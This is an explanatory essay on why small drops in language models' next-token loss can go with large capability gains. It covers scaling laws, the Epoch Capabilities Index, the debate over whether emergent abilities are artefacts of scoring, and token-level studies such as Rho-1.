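# Why Small Gains in Next-Token Loss Can Go With Large Gains in Capability

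## What next-token loss measures and why its changes look small

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, often many billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Developers call this stage pretraining and track its progress with a single figure, the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token.

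From one generation of models to the next, the loss usually falls by a few hundredths. Capability, meaning what a model can do when given a task, changes less steadily. Scores on some tests hardly move between generations, while scores on others jump. Developers have long cared how the two are related, because a large pretraining run is expensive and they want to know in advance how capable the resulting model will be. Recently the relation has become a policy question too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use the measure to inform shared safety standards. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which released Anthropic's own curve and described three drawbacks of basing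 a limit on loss.

### Computing the loss of a sentence

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how next-token loss is calculated. If each word is treated as one token, the model receives the words so far at each step, and the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

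| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability from the model | Minus the natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The last column adds up to 9.21, and dividing by three tokens gives a loss of 3.07. In general, for n tokens with probabilities p,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

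The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^3.07, or about 21.5. This means the model did about as well on this sentence as a guesser who, at every step, spread the probability evenly over 21 or 22 tokens that included the right one. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

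Pachocki describes a predictor as equivalent to a compressor. An ideal code uses more bits for a surprising token than for an expected one, and the number of bits is the token's loss in nats divided by 0.693. The three words above would take about 13.3 bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into fewer bits.

Because the loss is logarithmic, it responds to ratios of probabilities. Raising the probability of "chocolate" from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69 nat, exactly as much as raising another token from 50% to 100%. The loss is also a per-token figure, so small differences add up over a long text. If one model's loss is 0.03 nat lower than another's, the gap over a 1,000-token passage is 30 nats, and the better model gives the whole passage a probability e^30 times higher, a factor of about ten trillion. That gap may or may not matter for a given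 task, but 0.03 looks smaller than it is partly because it is measured per token.

### The loss floor and the easy tokens

No model can bring the loss on ordinary text to zero, because the earlier words don't fully determine the next one. After "I really like", a person might have written "chocolate", "this", "her" or many other words. If the next token were the result of a fair coin toss, the best possible predictor would give each side 50% and have a loss of 0.69 nats every time. The loss floor is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on a given text. The reducible loss is a model's loss minus this floor, and it is the only part that better training can remove.

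Many other tokens are already nearly certain. The second half of a long word, the closing bracket in a line of code, and the surname of a person the text has named ten times are all easy to guess, and small models predict them as well as large ones do. Improvement therefore has to come from the tokens between these extremes, which are predictable in principle but require knowledge or reasoning.

Averaging over all tokens can make such gains look small. As a rough example, imagine 1,000 tokens, of which 600 are easy, with a loss of 0.1 nat each, and 380 are open choices, with a loss of 4.8 nats each for any model. The other 20 depend on understanding the text. On each of those, a weaker model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, and a stronger model gives it 50%. This fivefold improvement lowers the average loss from 1.930 to 1.898 nats, a drop of 0.032 nat, or less than 2%.

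The mix of easy and open tokens varies with the kind of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested their DeepMind model, Chinchilla, on a public collection of many kinds of writing. They reported the loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Chinchilla scored 0.337 on computer code, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a set of mathematics exercises. These gaps are far larger than any gap between neighbouring generations of models, so two loss figures can be compared only if they come from the same text. OpenAI's published figures, for instance, come from code that the company kept out of training.

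### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated minimum loss, which the paper equates with the "entropy of natural text". The term with N is the error that a model of limited size would make even after perfect training. The term with D is the error added by training on a finite number of tokens.

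A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best use of a bigger computing budget is to raise N and D in equal proportion, so a tenfold budget means about 3.16 times as many parameters and tokens. The N term then shrinks to 68% of its previous value and the D term to 72%. Each tenfold increase in computation thus removes roughly 30% of the reducible loss and leaves the irreducible loss unchanged.

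The 2022 constants have since been corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They obtained a floor of 1.82, with 482.01/N^0.3478 and 2085.43/D^0.3658 for the other two terms. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed, and the 2022 paper had also rounded the exponents enough to bias its predictions. At Chinchilla's scale, the 2022 constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

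The recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter is narrower than it once seemed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio minimises only the training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers often deliberately train a small model far past it because the model is then cheap to run. The form of the law has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) starts from the same three terms and attributes the near-constant ratio of tokens to parameters to the two exponents being about equal.

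We can use the corrected constants to estimate the effect of more computation, starting from Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP).

| Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Loss (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Training with a thousand times the computation lowers the total loss by less than 6% but the reducible loss by 71%. Someone who looks only at the total will see little progress, even though most of the reducible loss has disappeared.

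The second way of counting depends on the floor, which is estimated from the fit and not observed directly. The two estimates, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by 0.12 nat, which is more than the total gain in the table, and Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the 1.82 estimate. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nat with the corrected constants and 0.23 with the original ones. The table also extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, the largest of which had 16 billion parameters. Any claim that a model has removed a particular share of its reducible loss is subject to these uncertainties.

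### Pretraining, post-training and the released model

A base model has finished pretraining and had no further training. It can continue a text, but it is not yet the assistant that people use. Post-training is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful outputs such as a correct solution to a problem. According to Kaplan, models learn in the RL stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Raschka, by contrast, says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to a task.

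Developers compute the loss on the base model, before any RL. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) nearly always score the released model, after post-training. So a chart that sets loss against benchmark results usually compares measurements of two different models, the base model and a version trained further from it. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after its pretraining. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss tracks perceived real-world performance, although it does not measure success at tasks.

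### Measuring capability with the ECI

Comparing loss with capability requires a measure of capability, and a single benchmark is a poor one because it covers a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on it, and strong models all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the approach, which resembles item response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

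As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates a capability c for every model, and a difficulty d and a slope a for every benchmark, all at the same time. It looks for the values that best account for the known scores under the formula

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model that moves from 145 to 150 on the index should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks with a slope of 0.08, and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. One ECI point therefore adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI when scores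 are in the middle of the range, and almost nothing on either when scores are close to 0 or 100%.

Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

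Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the index, and a model needs at least four informative scores to qualify. Early models have few scores, so their values are uncertain. Epoch AI put the original GPT-4 at 125.8 in a table from late 2025, with a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and at 126.2 in a newer table, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Values shift a little whenever new results come in, even for models whose own data have not changed. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, such as that developers can train towards the tests.

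Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to third-party notes on the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's code and added proprietary tests. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link these benchmarks to the ECI's, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

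### The puzzle and five views of it

Gopher and Chinchilla are an early, simple example of the problem. DeepMind trained Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and then Chinchilla with the same computation budget, changing little besides the split between parameters and tokens. The scaling law predicts that Chinchilla's loss is lower than Gopher's by 0.026 nat with the corrected constants, or 0.046 with the original ones. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla's ECI score is 111 and Gopher's is 104, although both intervals are more than 25 points wide.

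Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures, including the ECI, sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as that for other models. Developers also began using RL more heavily in the same months, and the pretraining loss does not reflect RL at all. Progress on the fourth measure, built from WeirdML, did not speed up, perhaps because RL training has not focused on its setting.

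There are five main views of how loss and capability are related. Some are compatible, but they differ mainly on whether two models with equal loss have equal capability, and whether you can predict a benchmark score from a loss.

- Sudden jumps come from how people score tasks, because a rule such as exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, can turn steady improvement into a leap.
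- A small average gain can hide large gains on a few decisive tokens, the ones on which the success of a whole answer depends.
- Falling loss brings new abilities at thresholds, so a modest further drop may be enough to produce something that no earlier model could do.
- Post-training matters more than loss, and two models with similar base models may end up far apart.
- Small loss gains bring small practical gains, and the flattening curve means roughly what it appears to mean.

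## The view that sudden jumps come from how tasks are scored

The simplest explanation for a sudden jump is that it comes from how the task is scored. A strict scoring rule such as exact match can hide steady improvement until the score suddenly climbs. Researchers developed this explanation in a dispute over "emergent abilities" that began in 2022.

### Emergent abilities and the tasks that showed them

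*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against training computation, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict the rise.

Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved problems before the question and the model answers without further training. The table lists some of the tasks and the model in which each ability appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models from the same period as GPT-3.

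| Task | Model | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
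| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the task in the last row, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM without the changes they had suggested. The 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance, but the 62-billion-parameter version did not.

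Such cases were common. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 emergent tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and 51 among the subject tests of MMLU. But the models compared were far apart in size, so any rise between two sizes would look like a jump. Gopher's two largest versions, for example, had 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger took about 43 times as much computation to train.

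Wei and colleagues noted that scoring long answers by exact match could make an accumulation of small improvements look like emergence. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at scales where the scores were still flat. However, they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers.

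### From loss to exact-match success

Suppose the correct answer to a question is k tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability p₁, the second a probability p₂ once the first is in place, and so on. The chance that it produces the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. Their logarithms add up to −k·l, where l is the average loss over the answer, so

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k = e^{-k\,l}$$

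If the loss on the answer tokens falls from 0.05 to 0.02 nat, the probability of the average token rises only from about 95% to 98%, but the effect on the whole answer depends on its length.

| Answer length (tokens) | Success at loss 0.05 | Success at loss 0.02 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 78% | 90% | 13 |
| 30 | 22% | 55% | 33 |
| 50 | 8% | 37% | 29 |
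| 200 | 0.005% | 1.8% | 1.8 |

The ratio between the two success rates keeps growing with answer length, from 1.2 at five tokens to about 400 at 200 tokens, but the gain in percentage points peaks at around 31 tokens and then shrinks. The same improvement can therefore look small on a test with one-word answers, look like a leap on a test with answers of a few dozen tokens, and not show up at all on a test with very long answers.

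The formula also limits what scoring can explain. Halving the loss on the answer turns the success rate into its square root, so 1% becomes 10%, and 10% becomes 32%. To go from 1% to 50%, the loss on the answer tokens has to fall by a factor of 6.6, whatever the length of the answer. The loss on ordinary text never falls that far between generations, but the loss on the answer to a sum can, because a sum has only one correct result and the lowest possible loss is close to zero. The l in the formula is therefore not the headline loss that developers publish, and a drop of 0.03 nat in headline loss doesn't mean the same drop on arithmetic.

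### Scoring the same answers in two ways

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generalized this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assumed that per-token loss falls smoothly as models grow, and showed that this smooth curve can look like a sudden jump if researchers use a scoring rule that distorts the per-token error, test with too few questions, or plot too few large models.

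The number of questions matters because a test with 100 questions can't measure a success rate far below 1%. The weaker model in the bottom row of the table above would get one answer right in about 22,000 attempts, so it would score zero on any ordinary test.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even though the answers are short, because a model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. If four successive models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 30%, 40%, 49% and 51%, they score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, here the squared gap between the probability and 1, fall gradually from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

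Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument first on arithmetic, the best-known case of emergence. They collected answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on the multiplication of two-digit numbers and the addition of four-digit numbers. With exact match, the scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. If the correct sum is 6912, for example, 6913 is off by one digit and 2045 is off by four. With this measure, the improvement was gradual. They also generated many more test problems and found that every model, including the smallest, had an exact-match accuracy above chance. That accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

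This test had only four data points, and the largest model was 26 times the size of the second-largest, which had 6.7 billion parameters. With a gap that wide, the results can't show whether the curve between those two models is smooth or has a kink.

The second test covered BIG-Bench. If abilities really appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, more than 92% of the emergent cases came from two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. Schaeffer and colleagues then used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

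If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause, so the 92% may not show that the metrics produce the jumps. The LaMDA result is stronger evidence because the task and model stayed the same and only the scoring method changed. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the problem of multiple comparisons. With some 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, a few combinations will show a jump by chance.

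For their third test, they produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any.

- Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy rose steadily with size. Counting a sequence as correct only if every character in it was right produced a jump.
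- An image classifier for handwritten digits showed the same pattern when it had to get up to five digits right at once. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on one digit is right only 59% of the time on five.

These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce the pattern, but they can't show that it produced every published example. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it did. They conclude that some abilities others had called emergent appear to be mirages, and they leave open whether language models can have real emergent abilities.

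### Where the independence assumption fails

Schaeffer and colleagues' version of the formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and equally likely. They acknowledge that this is false but defend it as an approximation that gives the right overall shape. For a single question, the formula doesn't need this assumption if the model samples its answer, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account. Problems arise when one average loss is used for many questions.

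A model's errors usually cluster in certain questions. If a model has an average loss of 0.05 per token on 50-token answers and every question is equally hard, it succeeds on 8% of them. If it instead has zero loss on half the answers and a loss of 0.10 per token on the other half, the average is still 0.05, but it succeeds on about 50% of the questions. When errors cluster like this, success rises almost in a straight line as the average loss falls. The formula predicts a sharp rise only to the extent that a model's errors are spread evenly over the questions.

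Scores also depend on how the tester collects answers. Testers often have the model pick the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 60% will then get a 50-token answer right every time, but with sampling it would almost never do so. The change from failure to success can therefore be even sharper than the formula implies. Departures from the reference answer also matter less when a question has several correct wordings, because the loss is measured on only one of them.

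In longer outputs, a model can still succeed after a wrong token, and errors affect one another. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the common argument that a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of a correct 100-token output. They point out that models often correct themselves partway through, and that most tokens in a long text become easier to predict as the context grows. They propose a higher error rate for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. Their formula combines other researchers' results, and nobody has yet fitted it to a benchmark.

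Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a dependence in the other direction, where earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The more mistakes the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

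In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) replaced the independence assumption for long mechanical tasks with a single correct output, such as arithmetic. They argue that small errors in attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. From this they derived a two-parameter formula that relates accuracy to task complexity. It closely fitted the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. They offer this explanation as an alternative to the claim that reasoning "collapses" when such tasks become long.

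### S-shaped benchmark curves

Scoring also shapes the results of benchmarks whose questions are all short. The score on such a benchmark usually follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It starts at a floor, such as the 25% that random guessing would get on a test with four options. The curve is steepest in the middle because most questions are of about average difficulty, so a model that reaches that level starts to get many of them right at about the same time. It flattens near the top because only the hardest and the faulty questions remain.

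The formula for the ECI in the previous section has the same shape, but it runs from 0 to 100%. Adding a floor g and a ceiling u gives

$$\text{score} = g + \frac{u-g}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope, as before. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that every loss drop of a given size raises a(c − d) by one unit. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%, a drop near the floor might raise the score from 26% to 28%. The same drop in the middle would raise it from 51% to 68%, and near the ceiling from 90% to 92%. A developer could see a gain of 2 points or of 17 from equally good work, depending only on where the model started.

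Models' MMLU scores have now gone through the whole curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the scores of OpenAI's models. The last column gives each score's position between the floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%.

| Model | MMLU score | Share of the range covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 11% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 93% |
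| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 95% |

GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, while GPT-4.1, after two more years of work, scored only 3.8 points higher than GPT-4. By the formula, the second improvement would have raised the score by about 14 points in the middle of the curve. On the underlying scale, it was only about a quarter as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The curve therefore accounts for much of the slowdown on MMLU, but not all of it.

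The estimate is rough, partly because it depends heavily on the ceiling. Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have no correct option or more than one, and others are too unclear to answer. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions had errors. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on that sample, and between 86% and 93% on only its questions without errors.

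A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%. A model can score higher by matching a wrong answer key, either by luck or because the question and its official answer were in its training data. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in law and formal logic, which they consider possible evidence of memorisation.

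Scores near the ceiling also vary with the version of the model and the way the tester runs the exam. Lee gives GPT-4o 88.7%, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* gives 85.7% for the November 2024 version. That difference is almost as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. GPT-2's 32.4% seems inconsistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that models with up to about 10 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2, did no better than guessing. The testing method may also explain this. Most of these scores come from models after post-training, so the history of MMLU shows the shape of the curve more clearly than the effect of loss alone.

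### Whether a jump in a strict score is a real jump

The main objection to the scoring explanation is that strict scores often measure what people want. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is little evidence of whether the model can add. If a model goes from 8% to 90% correct, it has become useful for addition, even if the probabilities of the individual digits rose smoothly.

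Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from near 0% to near 100% within a short period. The post argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, are like the hurdle because they have many steps and one wrong step can ruin the result. Researchers also often don't know how to break a task into steps until a model has solved it, so they may predict the next model's loss accurately without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

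Sinha and colleagues put numbers on this for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error means failure, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.5% accuracy per step, that length rises to 138 steps, and with 99.9% it rises to 693. These models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. In the running-total experiment, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models stayed above 50% accuracy for many more turns. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can give the impression of diminishing returns while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows quickly.

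The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether a model's outputs change abruptly, while Wei asks whether its usefulness does. Wei acknowledges that a smooth underlying curve is still valuable if it lets forecasters predict the strict score in advance. He had seen no substantial evidence that it did when he wrote, and later studies have tested this directly. Whether usefulness jumps for a user depends on the task. A report with three wrong sentences is still useful to someone who can correct them, but a program that won't run because of one wrong character may be useless until someone finds the error. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that measured whether human judgments of quality have such thresholds.

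### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

A second objection is that changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump. Wei and colleagues scored three of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks with several metrics that give partial credit, and the rise still came at the same scale under all of them. On one of the three, transliterating text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss on the answers also bent sharply at that scale. On the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved together through the smaller models and then separated at a certain scale. Wei also mentions tasks on which the score falls over several model sizes and then shoots up, and he doubts that any change of metric would make such a curve smooth.

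Work from 2025 and 2026 has added evidence on this side. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who concluded that continuous metrics do not remove the tipping point they saw as loss fell. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows very small models through training. In all five training runs, several continuous measures of the models' text changed within the same short period. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss kept falling smoothly. These were toy models and the change happened during training, so the result can't show what happens as large models get larger.

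No experiment can settle whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves steadily under a finer one, a question raised in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that scaling charts usually show one training run for each model size. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds (different random starting points) at each size, and tested them on sums longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model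 at each size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This contradicts the claim that continuous metrics make the jumps disappear. The results also undermine the idea that an ability appears at a fixed scale, because some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

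They found something similar with MMLU. Because training large models from scratch many times would have cost too much, they took two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomly reset each one's final layers 80 times. They then continued training on news articles mixed with a small share of MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the larger model scored around or above that level. Part of the early jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning the multiple-choice format, before knowledge of the subjects makes much difference. The smaller model's loss on the MMLU questions split into the same two groups,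 while the distribution of its ordinary training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak.

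## The view that small average gains hide large gains on a few decisive tokens

A difference that affects only a few tokens may not show up in an average over all tokens, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment. Some researchers think the same happens between generations of models. On this view, the average loss falls by only a few hundredths of a nat because the loss on most tokens barely changes, while the model gets much better at predicting a small number of decisive tokens.

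### A worked example

Suppose that one token in 100 is decisive. On these tokens, a weaker model gives the right token a probability of 10%, and a stronger model gives it 80%. The two models are equally good on all other tokens. The loss on each decisive token falls by 2.08 nats, from 2.30 to 0.22, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.021 nats.

If a 500-token answer has five decisive tokens that all have to be right, the weaker model succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 attempts. The stronger model succeeds with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%.

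The stronger model's total loss over the 500-token answer is 10.4 nats lower, and e^10.4 is about 33,000, the ratio of the two success rates. But most of the tokens could be different without making the answer wrong. If the 10.4 nats came from better predicting whether the writer would use "so" or "therefore", the model would be no better at the task.

Between these extremes, the effect shrinks quickly as the gain spreads over more tokens. In this table, the average drop in loss is always 0.021 nat and each decisive token starts at 10% probability. The share of tokens that split the gain equally varies, but it always includes the decisive ones.

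| Share of tokens that improve | New probability of each decisive token | Success with five decisive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 33% |
| 2% | 28% | 0.18% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.008% |
| 100% | 10.2% | 0.0011% |

The gain in success rate also depends on how probable the decisive tokens already were. If a later model raises the probability of each decisive token from 80% to 99%, the average loss falls by 0.002 nat, a tenth of the earlier drop, but the success rate rises from 33% to 95%, a bigger gain in percentage points than before.

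These numbers are invented. For real models to behave like this, the loss has to fall unevenly across tokens, with the larger drops on the tokens that tasks depend on. There is good evidence that the drops are uneven, but much less that the larger ones are on those tokens.

### How unevenly the loss falls

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They then sorted these tokens by how their loss had changed.

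| Loss during training | Share of tokens | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% | The model had already learned them |
| High at first, then lower | 26% | The model learned them during this training |
| Low at first, then higher | 12% | Unexplained |
| High throughout | 11% | The text itself is probably unpredictable there |

The average loss fell smoothly, but only about a quarter of the tokens clearly improved, and one in eight got worse. That quarter is far more than the one in 100 in the worked example, so the gains were much less concentrated. TinyLlama was also a small model with a lot left to learn about mathematics. A frontier model has probably already learned more of the easy tokens, which would leave a smaller share to improve, but the experiment can't show that.

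Lin and colleagues then tested whether a model does better if it trains only on the useful tokens. They first trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. For each token in the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model being trained. A large difference means the token is learnable but the model being trained hasn't learned it yet. That model still received all the text as input, but it was trained to predict only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the largest difference. In the table below, GSM8K is a set of school word problems and MATH is a set of competition problems.

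| Model and training | Tokens it learned from | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, all tokens | 15 billion | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
| TinyLlama, selected tokens | 9 billion | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B, all tokens | 15 billion | 42.9% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B, selected tokens | 10.5 billion | 66.9% | 31.0% | 66.2% |

These are large gains from fewer tokens, but much of the benefit probably came from the reference model. Its training data included synthetic problems from GPT models, so the method favoured tokens that resembled the tests. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead, the best version of the method still raised TinyLlama's average over six tests, but by only 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%.

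They also compared loss with accuracy at five points during training. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose along a regular curve as the loss on the selected tokens fell. Accuracy did not rise as the loss on the unselected tokens fell, and if anything it dropped.

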